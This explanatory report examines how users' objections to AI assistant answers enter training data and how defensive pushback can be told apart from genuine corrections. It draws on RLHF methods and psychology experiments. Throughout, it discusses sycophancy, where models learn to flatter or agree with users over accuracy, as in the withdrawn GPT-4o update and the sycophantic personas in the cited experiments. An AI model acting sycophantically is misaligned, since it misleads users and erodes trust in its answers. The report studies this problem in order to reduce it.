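# Telling defensive pushback from genuine corrections in user feedback

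## What a user's objection can mean, and how it enters training

Companies that run AI assistants collect users' reactions to answers. Some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and others write back with a complaint, a correction or a request to try again. Developers train on some of these reactions so that later versions produce more of the answers users liked and fewer of the ones they rejected. An objection is any negative reaction to an answer, including a request to change it. Only some objections point to a real fault in the answer.

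Suppose a user shares a plan for a meal-delivery business that would spend 40 dollars on advertising to win each customer and earn 25 dollars from that customer before they cancel. The assistant correctly points out that the business will lose 15 dollars per customer. The user, who has already told family and friends about the company, clicks thumbs-down. A second user asks an assistant to add up a column of invoices, gets a total of 1,480 instead of 1,840, and also clicks thumbs-down. The logs record both cases in the same form, as a conversation, an answer and a negative click.

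The click on the invoice total is a genuine correction, an objection to an answer that was wrong or failed the request. The founder's click may be defensive pushback, an objection to a sound answer because it threatened the user's self-view. A person's self-view is what they believe about their own traits, abilities and worth. Information that contradicts a favourable or firmly held self-view is a self-threat. Psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to self-threats. The click alone doesn't show the founder's motive. Perhaps the founder only wanted help with the wording, or misread the sentence about advertising.

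### How a reaction becomes training data

When a user rates an answer, the company can often train on the whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this applies even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic may also train on rated consumer conversations, which it stores for up to five years, according to the consumer edition of its *Is my data used for model training?* page. According to the commercial edition, Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may do so if a user clicks thumbs up or down.

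Users rarely click to give feedback, though. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant left a heart reaction on about 0.1% of its messages. Follow-up messages are far more common. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% expressed no explicit view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, so almost all the explicit written feedback in that sample was objection.

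Objections differ in how much information they give a developer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort them with a scheme from earlier work. A user may rephrase the request, say the answer was wrong without saying how, say it was wrong and supply the fix, or ask for something missing. An objection that gives no reason or evidence, such as "that's wrong", is bare pushback, and a thumbs-down without a comment is no more informative.

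The best-known way to train a model on human judgments starts with preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the one a person preferred. That person is often a detached rater, who judges answers to someone else's question and has no personal stake in them, but consumer products also ask their users to choose between two answers. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other one, and both may be wrong.

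From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a model that scores answers and whose scores then steer the training of the assistant. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the usual method adjusts the scores $r$ to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the rater prefers $y_c$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training shifts the gap in favor of whichever response the rater chose, so a label from someone who preferred flattery affects training as much as a label from someone who caught a mistake.

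A single click rates one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. Han and colleagues therefore labelled a million answers from live traffic, using 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% so that their reward model had enough examples to learn from. The model estimates the probability that an answer will get a heart, given the conversation so far. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe similar predictors for Meta's chat characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. They tried to predict behaviours including a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user carries on within ten minutes.

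All these models predict what a user will do, so an answer's truth affects the score only through its effect on the user's behaviour. Nie and colleagues judged their click predictors unfit to be a direct training target. The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest answer. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so flattery raised the score.

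OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Developers combine several signals, and the weight given to each affects the result. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then compared versions in which the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another signal in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong" but also that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Both can be true, since a signal that is usually right can still make most of its errors in the same direction.

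Some methods don't need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation uses a preference pair to raise the assistant's probability of giving the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model before this training. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Lambert mentions as an option for one-sided signals, can learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the follow-up message itself. In their example a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the complaint to the same model as a hint and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been. For the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) $y_i$, with conversation $x$ and follow-up $o$, the training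 signal is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The surplus words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training pushes them down. Nobody has to label anything. This works well when the complaint is right, as it is here. If the founder writes "you're wrong, the plan is sound", and the model would soften its warning on seeing that message, the same arithmetic pushes down the words of a correct warning. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden preferences of the user in the conversation. Those preferences need not include hearing about a 15-dollar loss.

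The resulting fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Users can cause it without meaning to, by rewarding agreement somewhat more often than the answers deserve. Lambert records an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. Using detached raters instead keeps the asker's self-image out of the judgment, but it also loses what the asker knows about the subject, which in the founder's case is a good deal.

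### Was the answer wrong, and why did the user object?

Training on user objections requires determining whether the answer was wrong. This is a separate question from why the user objected, but people easily confuse the two because an angry message looks like a sign of a bad argument. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| When a user objects | The answer threatened the user's self-view | The answer did not threaten it |
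|---|---|---|
| **The answer was sound** | Defensive pushback, if the threat prompted the objection: the founder rejects a correct warning about losses. | Unfounded for some other reason: a user who asked for a summary now wants a translation. |
| **The answer was wrong** | Genuine correction from a hurt user: the assistant misread 52 dollars as 25 and condemned a workable plan. | Genuine correction: a user sees that the invoices come to 1,840. |

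Whether the objection is valid (the row) should decide what training does with it. The user's motive (the column) matters only as evidence of validity, and is never proof. A founder who feels insulted may go through the assistant's reasoning line by line and find a misread figure, while a calm user may insist on a date they have misremembered. The same message can also express hurt at a criticism and correctly identify a mistake in it.

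Many unfounded objections involve no self-threat. Users change their minds about what they want, misunderstand answers, and differ in taste, with some preferring a long explanation and others a single line. Liu and colleagues note that many requests are also ambiguous from the start, so a user who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" may be pointing out a failure or adding a wish they had not thought of before.

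One message can mix several of these. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model split each message into parts and compare each part with the set of answers that would fully satisfy the original request. A part is "Fix" if every answer in that set must have the property it names, and "Spec" if only some of them do. Everything else is "Null", including conflicting instructions and separate requests. In their example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fix, a wish for a kitchen analogy is Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null. A false correction is Null by this definition, because no valid answer could satisfy it. However, the model can only label it correctly if it detects that the correction is false, so the method still depends on telling false corrections from true ones.

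Users also object when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues found negative reactions to valid refusals of sensitive requests, and corrected about 572 such labels while building a dataset of some 186,000 examples. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Such cases are few. Liu and colleagues found refusals in under 3% of responses in two large sets of conversations, and refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere.

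### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the proportions work. An assistant gives 1,000 answers, 220 of which are unwelcome to the user. Users object to half of all wrong answers, 20% of correct answers that are unwelcome, and 2% of other correct answers.

| | Unwelcome answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 200 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 80 |
| Objections to sound answers | 40 | 14 |
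| Objections to wrong answers | 10 | 40 |
| Share of objections that are valid | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 54 (74%) |

The assistant's error rate is similar in both columns, at 9% and 10%. The share of objections that are valid differs much more, at 20% and 74%, almost entirely because the two groups of users differ in how readily they object to sound answers. A developer who pools all 104 objections sees that 48% are valid, but can't tell from that figure that it averages two very different groups.

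Some of the 40 unfounded objections to unwelcome answers come from taste or misunderstanding rather than defensiveness. If 2% of users object to any sound answer for those reasons, they account for about 4 of the 40 objections.

Discarding every objection to an unwelcome answer would remove 40 of the 54 unfounded objections, but also 10 of the 50 genuine corrections. Those 10 are the only corrections the developer has for unwelcome answers, so an assistant trained on the remaining feedback would get no signal from users when its criticism was mistaken. The absence of an objection doesn't show that an answer was right either, since users didn't object to 50 of the 100 wrong answers.

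An objection is more likely to be valid if it gives a specific, checkable reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of valid objections name a particular error that someone could look up or recalculate ("you read 52 as 25"), while only 10% of unfounded ones do. Among objections to unwelcome answers, 6 valid ones and 4 unfounded ones would then give such a reason, so the valid share rises from 20% of all objections to 60% of those with a reason. For other answers, it rises from 74% to about 94%. Objections without such a reason are less likely to be valid. For unwelcome answers, only 4 of those 40 objections are valid, or 10%.

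Checking whether a user's reason is true separates valid objections from invalid ones better than noting that the user gave a reason. If a check confirms nine in ten of the true reasons and wrongly passes one in ten of the false ones, the 6 valid and 4 invalid objections become 5.4 and 0.4 on average, so 93% of those that pass are valid. How the user felt hardly matters after that. The founder's objection would quickly fail such a check, because 25 minus 40 is a loss, but there is no comparable test for an objection to being told that a cover letter sounds arrogant. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents trained with simulated users. It treats the user's next message as noisy evidence about the step before it and keeps verified completion of the task as the governing objective.

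## Psychology experiments on feedback that threatens the self-view

Many objections give no reason that anyone can check, so a developer sorting them must rely mostly on signs of why the user objected. Psychologists have theorised about such motives since the 1930s. In a typical experiment, they give participants feedback about themselves, often made-up, and record whether participants believe it, how they feel about it and whether they want more.

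Much of this work tests two theories. According to self-enhancement theory, people want to see themselves favourably and want others to see them favourably too. According to self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann set out in 1983, people want others to confirm what they already firmly believe about themselves, even when it is unfavourable. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, give two reasons why people might want this. A stable self-view helps them feel that they can predict and control what happens to them. Confirmation also keeps their dealings with others smooth, since people who overrate someone soon ask too much of them.

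### Where the two theories disagree

Both theories imply that people with a positive self-view will welcome praise and resist criticism, but they differ over people with a negative self-view. Suppose a user convinced they write badly shows an assistant a good cover letter, and the assistant correctly says it is good. A user driven by self-enhancement should be pleased, while one driven by self-verification should resist. They might reply that the assistant is only being polite, which would be defensive pushback even though the assistant had complimented them.

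Kwang and Swann (2010) quantify the disagreement in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* They measure self-enhancement as people's average preference for praise over criticism, whatever their self-view (a main effect). They measure self-verification as the difference in that preference between people with positive and negative self-views (an interaction). The invented ratings below show how welcome each group finds each kind of feedback, on a scale from 0 to 10.

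| Motive at work | Positive self-view: praise / criticism | Negative self-view: praise / criticism | Average preference for praise | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement only | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-verification only | 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 8 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 3 | 4 |

When both motives are at work, this measure can show self-verification even if everyone, including people with a negative self-view, likes praise better than criticism.

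Swann and colleagues tested whether people ever prefer unfavorable feedback that confirms how they see themselves. They first had 486 students rate themselves on intellect, sport, looks, art and music, and social skills. Among students with very low self-esteem, 80% still named at least one strength, and among those with very high self-esteem, 65% named at least one weakness. The same person could therefore have both favorable and unfavorable self-views to confirm.

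In the first experiment, an experimenter typed the answers of 42 women students into a computer, which made noises for 17 seconds as if it were analysing their personalities. The students then chose which parts of the supposed analysis to see. Swann and colleagues focused on 20 students who rated themselves clearly high on one attribute and clearly low on another. Half of these students most wanted to read about their best attribute, and only 5% about their worst. But for each attribute, they also had to pick two questions from three that invited praise and three that invited criticism. They picked an average of 1.30 questions inviting praise and 0.70 inviting criticism about their best attribute. They picked an average of 0.75 inviting praise and 1.25 inviting criticism about their worst. Students with high and low overall self-esteem chose in much the same way.

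The preference for criticism disappeared when the researchers included all 42 students, some of whom thought even their worst attribute was fairly good. These students split their questions about that attribute evenly. The effect seems to require a clearly negative self-view.

A second experiment, with 48 pairs of college roommates, found the same pattern when the feedback came from the roommate instead of the computer. In a third, 26 students met three strangers and then read three invented evaluations. One praised the student's best attribute, one praised their worst attribute, and one criticised their worst attribute. About 85% would rather spend time with the person who had praised their best attribute than with either of the others. Sixteen of the 26 preferred the person who had criticised their worst attribute to the one who had praised it. That is weak evidence, because a preference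 this strong would turn up about 7% of the time if students had no preference.

Swann and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, people with negative self-views sought unfavourable feedback but felt as bad as everyone else when they received it. A user may sincerely ask an assistant to be brutal about their spelling and still click thumbs-down on the reply.

### Arguing with feedback

Far fewer experiments cover people arguing with feedback, as a user who objects does, than people choosing it. In a 1982 study by Swann and Hill, people who saw themselves as dominant or submissive heard that they came across as the opposite. Participants who had a chance to discredit this feedback did so, and their descriptions of themselves barely changed afterwards.

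Swann and Hill measured how strongly participants questioned or refuted the feedback they had heard. Kwang and Swann later calculated effect sizes from the results for 24 people, expressed as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was .47 for self-verification and .00 for self-enhancement, so people resisted feedback that didn't match their self-view, and whether it was flattering made no difference. With only 24 people, though, the data are compatible with a true self-verification correlation anywhere from about .08 to .73.

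A thesis by Kaufman used a similar set-up and found the opposite. Participants again saw themselves as dominant or submissive, but the experimenter told them beforehand that one of these traits was more desirable. An accomplice then told them that they seemed dominant or submissive. Participants changed both their behaviour and their self-descriptions towards the desirable trait, whatever they had believed at the start. Perhaps people defend an old self-view mainly when nobody has told them that another one is better. Most feedback from an AI assistant makes it quite clear what is better, such as a good cover letter rather than a bad one.

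### What the combined studies show

Kwang and Swann pooled results from the studies in which researchers measured people's self-views and gave them both favourable and unfavourable feedback. The pooled correlations varied considerably with the kind of response measured.

| Response | Studies (participants) | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements: is the feedback accurate, who caused the result, what do people remember | 38 (3,974) | .18 | .30 |
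| Feelings: mood, anxiety, liking, satisfaction | 25 (4,112) | .29 | .13 |
| Choosing which feedback or evaluator to have | 19 (1,624) | .22 | .25 |
| Quality of a relationship in which rejection is likely | 10 (1,529) | .31 | .08 |
| Quality of a relationship in which rejection is unlikely | 5 (862) | .05 | .19 |
| Arguing with the feedback | 1 (24) | .00 | .47 |

People's feelings depend mostly on whether feedback is positive or negative, while their judgements depend more on whether it fits what they already believe. Kwang and Swann report that the gap between the two columns is statistically significant in each of the first five rows. However, their test values imply that they based the margin of error on the number of participants rather than the number of studies, which makes the results look far more certain than they are. With the number of studies instead, the gap for feelings remains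 significant (about 0.15, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.25), as do both gaps for relationships. The gap for judgements shrinks to 0.07 in favour of self-verification, and its range includes zero. There is no detectable gap for choosing feedback.

Ratings of accuracy are the closest measure to a user's claim that an answer is wrong. For these ratings, the two correlations are almost equal, at .31 for self-enhancement and .33 for self-verification, though the paper's significance test oddly favours self-enhancement. The safest conclusion is that people tend to find feedback less accurate if it is unflattering, and also if it contradicts their self-view.

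A thumbs-down could express a feeling or a judgement. If users mostly click to show how an answer made them feel, most defensive clicks will fall on criticism. If they click to say that the answer is wrong, some defensive clicks will also fall on praise that the user can't believe. The distinction matters little for most users. Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70% of people have positive self-views, and both theories imply that those people will resist criticism.

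The rows on relationships reflect the risk of being left. Criticism from someone a person is dating may mean that the relationship is about to end, whereas a spouse's criticism usually doesn't. Kwang and Swann set aside one experiment with 50 people because it mixed criticism with rejection. Its participants expected a critical evaluator to reject them, and the preference for an evaluator who matched their self-view reversed (a correlation of −.62). An AI assistant can't leave its user, so users with negative self-views should be relatively willing to hear criticism from one, although none of these studies tested that.

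### Believing criticism without wanting it

Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, accepts that people with negative self-views choose critical feedback, but denies that they want their self-views confirmed. He asks the reader to imagine a duckling that is sure it is ugly and can spend time with either a duckling that thinks it beautiful or one that thinks it ugly. If it wants to learn about itself, it chooses the critic, because it believes the admirer is mistaken and can't teach it anything. It still wishes the critic were wrong. Gregg argues that depressed people likewise choose criticism they dislike because they can believe it, while the praise they would prefer is not believable to them.

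This account needs no special motive to protect an identity, and it fits several results that advocates of self-verification had themselves published. In their experiments, people's choice of feedback tracked how accurate they thought it was, not how desirable they found it. People with negative self-views were about as upset by criticism, and about as cheered by praise, as everyone else. Gregg finds this odd if criticism satisfies a need, because satisfying a need should be at least a little reassuring.

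Gregg then tested the idea by asking people whether they wanted the feedback to be true. In one study, 179 participants, mostly women students, imagined hearing flattering or critical statements about their whole personality. The lower their self-esteem, the more plausible they found the criticism and the less plausible the praise (correlations of about .4). But participants with lower self-esteem wanted the criticism to be true slightly less than others did (a correlation of about .2), whereas self-verification theory implies that they should want it more. In another study, 141 school students and parents imagined that someone called Chris had judged their looks or their intelligence. Those with a negative self-view again found criticism more believable (a correlation of about .5), but everyone wanted Chris to be right when flattering and wrong when critical.

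Both studies relied on imagined feedback, and people may predict their own reactions badly. The second also had few participants with negative self-views, the group that matters most. Only a quarter thought they were unattractive, and even fewer thought they were unintelligent.

Defenders of self-verification can answer that the sense of accuracy is biased, so that people find feedback that matches their self-view credible because they want it to match. Kwang and Swann also question whether feelings reveal what people want any better than choices do. They suggest that people may feel good about praise because it usually leads to other things, such as a job or a friend. Some evidence also comes from an earlier experiment by Swann and others, in which participants explained aloud why they had picked a critical evaluator. Raters classed some of the explanations as relief at having a self-view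 confirmed. Gregg objects that the published examples mostly mention accuracy and that only one participant speaks of feeling at ease.

The dispute affects how to classify a user who rejects correct praise of their cover letter. If Gregg is right, the user is sincerely mistaken and might change their mind when the assistant points to particular good sentences. If self-verification theory is right, the user is protecting an identity and might not be persuaded this way. Either way, the praise was correct, so a developer should not train the assistant to withhold it.

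Both camps also agree that when people with negative self-views had to choose an evaluator in a hurry, they more often picked the one who thought well of them, and they turned to the critic only when they had time to reflect. A thumbs-down takes a second and a written complaint takes longer, so clicks may reflect the simple preference for praise more than messages do.

### How people discredit unwelcome feedback

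Instead of disputing bad news about themselves, people can doubt the test that produced it, belittle whoever delivered it, or decide that the trait in question doesn't matter much. Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2025), in *The Ego's Bodyguard*, measured all three reactions in one experiment with 1,744 adults from a German online panel. They registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

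Participants looked at 20 photographs of people's eyes and judged what each person was feeling. The researchers presented this as a test of social sensitivity that was still in development, which gave participants an ordinary reason to comment on its quality. They then told participants, at random and regardless of their answers, that they had done better than either 80% or only 20% of people. Everyone rated the test, the researchers' competence and the importance of social sensitivity. They also rated pictures of everyday objects, such as a mug and a coat hanger, so that the researchers could tell whether bad news makes people more negative about everything.

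The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*, which is measured in standard deviations. The last column, calculated from *d*, gives the share of people whose result could be correctly identified from a single rating, using the best cut-off. The calculation assumes equal groups with bell-shaped ratings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What participants rated | Effect of a bad result (*d*) | Correctly identified from this rating |
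|---|---|---|
| Whether the test is valid | −0.84 | 66% |
| Whether the researchers are competent | −0.62 | 62% |
| Whether social sensitivity is important | −0.19 | 54% |
| Whether a mug or coat hanger is likeable | −0.25 | 55% |

Participants doubted the test and belittled the researchers much more than a general bad mood would explain. A bad mood could explain why they played down the trait, since the feedback affected their ratings of it no more than their ratings of the mug. Heine and colleagues suggest that people who had volunteered for a study of social perception found it awkward to call the subject unimportant. A user who has just spent an hour on a cover letter may find it similarly awkward to call the letter unimportant.

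The participants had also rated the test beforehand, after seeing one sample item. Those who got a bad result then lowered their rating by 0.89 standard deviations, while those who got a good result raised theirs by 0.12. Both results were baseless, so people who doubted the test after a bad result were right to do so. The experiment shows a bias only because people who got a good result did not doubt the test too.

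How strongly people reacted depended a little on their overall self-esteem and much more on how socially sensitive they had thought they were before the test. The higher they had placed themselves, the more they trusted the test after a good result (a standardised slope of 0.19) and the less they trusted it after a bad one (−0.38). Narcissism about being helpful and caring showed a similar pattern, with slopes of 0.25 and −0.20. People who said they wanted accurate self-knowledge discounted the test and the researchers more than others did, although Heine and colleagues had expected them to be less defensive. People who described themselves as mindful also doubted the test more. A user's statement that they want honest feedback is therefore poor evidence that they will take it well.

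It is tempting to read all this as wounded pride, but some of it could be sensible reasoning. Suppose a person gives a test a probability $v$ of working. A working test gives the right result 90% of the time, and a useless one says "high" or "low" at random. If the person believes with probability $h$ that they are socially sensitive, then after a low result they should put the chance that the test works at

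$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{low})=\frac{v\,(0.9-0.8h)}{v\,(0.9-0.8h)+0.5\,(1-v)}$$

Suppose people start with 70% trust in the test ($v=0.7$) and then get a low result. Someone who had no idea how sensitive they were ($h=0.5$) should still trust the test at 70%. Someone who was 90% sure they were sensitive should drop to 46%, and someone who thought it only 20% likely should rise to 78%. After a high result, the person who was 90% sure should trust the test more, at 79%. Heine and colleagues found this pattern, and the formula produces it without a term for pride. The formula also produces the self-verification pattern, much as Gregg would expect.

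An experienced founder who doubts an assistant's verdict on their business may therefore be defensive, or may be confident for good reasons that the assistant doesn't have. Heine and colleagues can't separate these possibilities either. They acknowledge that self-verification may have affected the ratings, and Heine repeats in an interview (Dolan, 2025, *Psychology researchers uncover how personality relates to rejection of negative feedback*) that people with low self-esteem may have found bad results more credible. They also tested only one trait, so nobody knows yet whether people would react as strongly to bad news about their intelligence or their looks.

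People can also accept a bad result and refuse the blame. Psychologists call the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances self-serving bias. Heine and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Campbell and Sedikides, who concluded that self-threat makes the bias stronger. People who think well of themselves show it most. In Kwang and Swann's pooled results from studies of how people explain their successes and failures, the general bias had a correlation of .14, and the part that depended on a person's self-view had one of .27. A user showing this bias might tell an assistant "you misunderstood what I was going for", but that complaint is also very often true.

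### When feedback draws attention to the self

These experiments record how people judge feedback and its source. Other research measures how feedback affects performance. Its best-known result comes from Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), which covered 607 effect sizes and 23,663 observations. Telling people how well they were doing a task improved their performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of these interventions made performance worse.

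Sampling error doesn't explain the bad results, and neither does whether the feedback was positive or negative. Assuming a bell-shaped spread, an average effect of 0.41 with a third of results below zero means the effects have a standard deviation of nearly 1. These figures come from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa). Each study supplied between four and five effect sizes on average, so the 607 effect sizes are not independent of one another.

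Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain the variation. Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in *Feedback Interventions*, set out its reasoning in three steps:

1. People steer their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard, and a gap between the two moves them to act.
2. Attention is limited, so a gap affects behaviour only if the person attends to it.
3. Feedback changes what people attend to, and so it changes which gaps they try to close.

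People can focus their attention at three levels. At the lowest, they think about how to carry out the details of the task. In the middle, they think about the task as a whole and how hard to work at it. At the top, they think about themselves, including what the result means for their standing and self-image. According to the theory, feedback helps less as attention moves up towards the self.

An assistant could comment on the same cover letter at any of these levels. "The second paragraph repeats the first" is about a detail, "This draft isn't ready to send yet" is about the task as a whole, and "You come across as arrogant" is about the writer. The last comment creates a gap between how the writer sees themselves and how the assistant described them. The writer could close that gap by editing the letter, but it is quicker to decide that the assistant is a poor judge of people.

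Kluger and DeNisi argue that attention to the self should hurt performance because it uses up mental effort that the task needs and stirs up emotions that get in the way. In their data, feedback helped less when it contained praise or destructive criticism. It helped more on simple or familiar tasks, which leave effort to spare, and when people already had a clear goal. AI assistants often compliment users before correcting them. By this theory, the compliment could make the correction less useful, because it turns users' attention to themselves just before the part about the work.

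Support for the theory is moderate. Kluger and DeNisi tested it by comparing groups of existing studies, and the studies that used praise may have differed from the rest in many other ways. They called the theory preliminary and could not say which features of a task make feedback work. CEBMa's later review confirms that the effects vary widely and depend on circumstances, but that finding is also consistent with many other theories.

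A larger difficulty for judging user feedback is that the theory covers how well people perform after feedback, not how they rate whoever gave it. A writer may resent a comment and give it a thumbs-down, yet write a better letter because of it. Applying the theory to objections requires assuming that people whose attention is on themselves will complain about the feedback or its source and say little about the task. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure it.

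### Signs that an objection may be defensive

Taken together, the experiments suggest several things a developer could look for in an objection. Each sign below can also accompany a genuine correction.

| Sign | Example | Basis | Why the user may still be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the source | "You know nothing about business." | Bad results lowered ratings of the researchers (*d* = −0.62). | The assistant may have misread 52 dollars as 25. |
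| Disputes the standard | "Nobody judges a company by its first customers." | Bad results lowered ratings of the test (*d* = −0.84). | The standard may not suit this case. |
| Plays down the subject | "Spelling doesn't matter here anyway." | The effect was small (*d* = −0.19), no larger than general bad mood. | In a note to a friend, it may not. |
| Shifts the blame | "You misunderstood what I was going for." | People tend to put failure down to circumstances, especially under self-threat. | Assistants do misunderstand requests. |
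| Names no error in the task | "That's wrong." | This follows from feedback intervention theory with an extra assumption. | Many people don't explain valid complaints. |
| Follows a remark about the person | The assistant had just written "you come across as arrogant". | Praise and destructive criticism both made feedback less useful. | The remark may have been unfair. |
| Defends a strength the user has claimed | "I've run three companies, so I'd know." | Confidence in the trait was the best predictor of doubting the test. | Experience makes people more likely to be right. |

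Some of these signs are easier for a developer to use than others. A developer can see from the assistant's own message whether it has just made a remark about the user, without guessing at the user's mood, and can also change how the assistant words its criticism. If users object often after personal remarks but seldom after the same criticism worded in terms of the task, the wording is a likely cause, and the assistant could drop the personal remarks and keep the criticism.

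The signs in the user's message are harder to interpret. Even from the strongest reaction in the experiment by Heine and colleagues, a reader would correctly identify who had received bad news only 66% of the time, and participants reported their reactions on a detailed questionnaire, whereas real users write a line or click a button. More importantly, the experiment compared people who had heard bad news with people who had heard good news. A developer needs to compare people who object to a sound answer with people who object to a wrong one. Heine and colleagues could not do this because every participant received a false result.

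We lack a figure for how often each sign appears in genuine corrections. In the invented example, users object to 50 unwelcome answers, and 10 of those objections are valid. Suppose half of the 40 unfounded objections attack the assistant. If half of the valid ones do too, the sign doesn't help, because 20% of objections are valid with or without it. If only a quarter of the valid ones do, about 11% of the objections that attack the assistant are valid (2.5 of 22.5), compared with 27% of the rest (7.5 of 27.5). The sign would then help a little, but most objections without it would still be unfounded, and discarding those with it would lose a quarter of the genuine corrections.

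Almost none of this research used an AI as the source of the feedback. The closest case is the 1989 experiment with a sham computer, in which students asked the computer for criticism of their weak points, much as others later asked their roommates. This is slight evidence that people treat a machine's opinion of them like a person's. It covers only what the students asked to read, not how they rated the computer afterwards. Ratings of that kind come from experiments in which an AI disagrees with its users.

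## Experiments in which users rate AI that disagrees with them

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to an AI that agrees with them or one that disagrees, then compare the ratings. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference in ratings comes from the AI's answers and not from who received them. But researchers can't tell from that difference why users gave a low rating. A disagreeing answer may have hurt their self-image, or it may have been rude or wrong.

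### Disapproval of the user's conduct

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute described on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

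Participants in the live chat rated the affirming model's answers 9% higher in quality, a gap of 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Afterwards, they were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

The reported margin of error implies that the gap in quality ratings is about a third of a standard deviation. In a random pair of ratings, one from each group, the affirming answer's rating would be higher about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of such ratings would probably learn even this modest preference.

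It is less clear that the low ratings were defensive. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told one model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had also deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts, so the second model probably condemned some participants who didn't deserve it, and a low rating from one of them is a genuine correction.

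The imagined disputes offer a better standard of correctness, because forum readers had already judged them. But participants were defending someone else's behaviour, which should weaken any threat to their self-view. The gap in quality ratings was 9% in one of these experiments and 15% in the other, no smaller than in the live chat. If defensiveness were the main cause, the gap should be larger when people are defending their own conduct. The comparison is only suggestive, since a single message also differs from an eight-turn conversation in other ways.

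### An assistant told to put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a milder form of disagreement than disapproving of everything a user does. They used instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini different personas. The accuracy-first persona had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. There were two other personas, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, and a default version with no special instructions.

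Naveed and Fain first tested each persona on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one persona, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using a persona's feedback.

| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Respect rating, relative to accuracy-first | Satisfaction rating, relative to accuracy-first | Average improvement in emails |
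|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Participants gave the ratings on five-point scales, and a language model graded the emails from 0 to 5. Participants rated the accuracy-first persona clearly lowest on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it about half a point less than the default.

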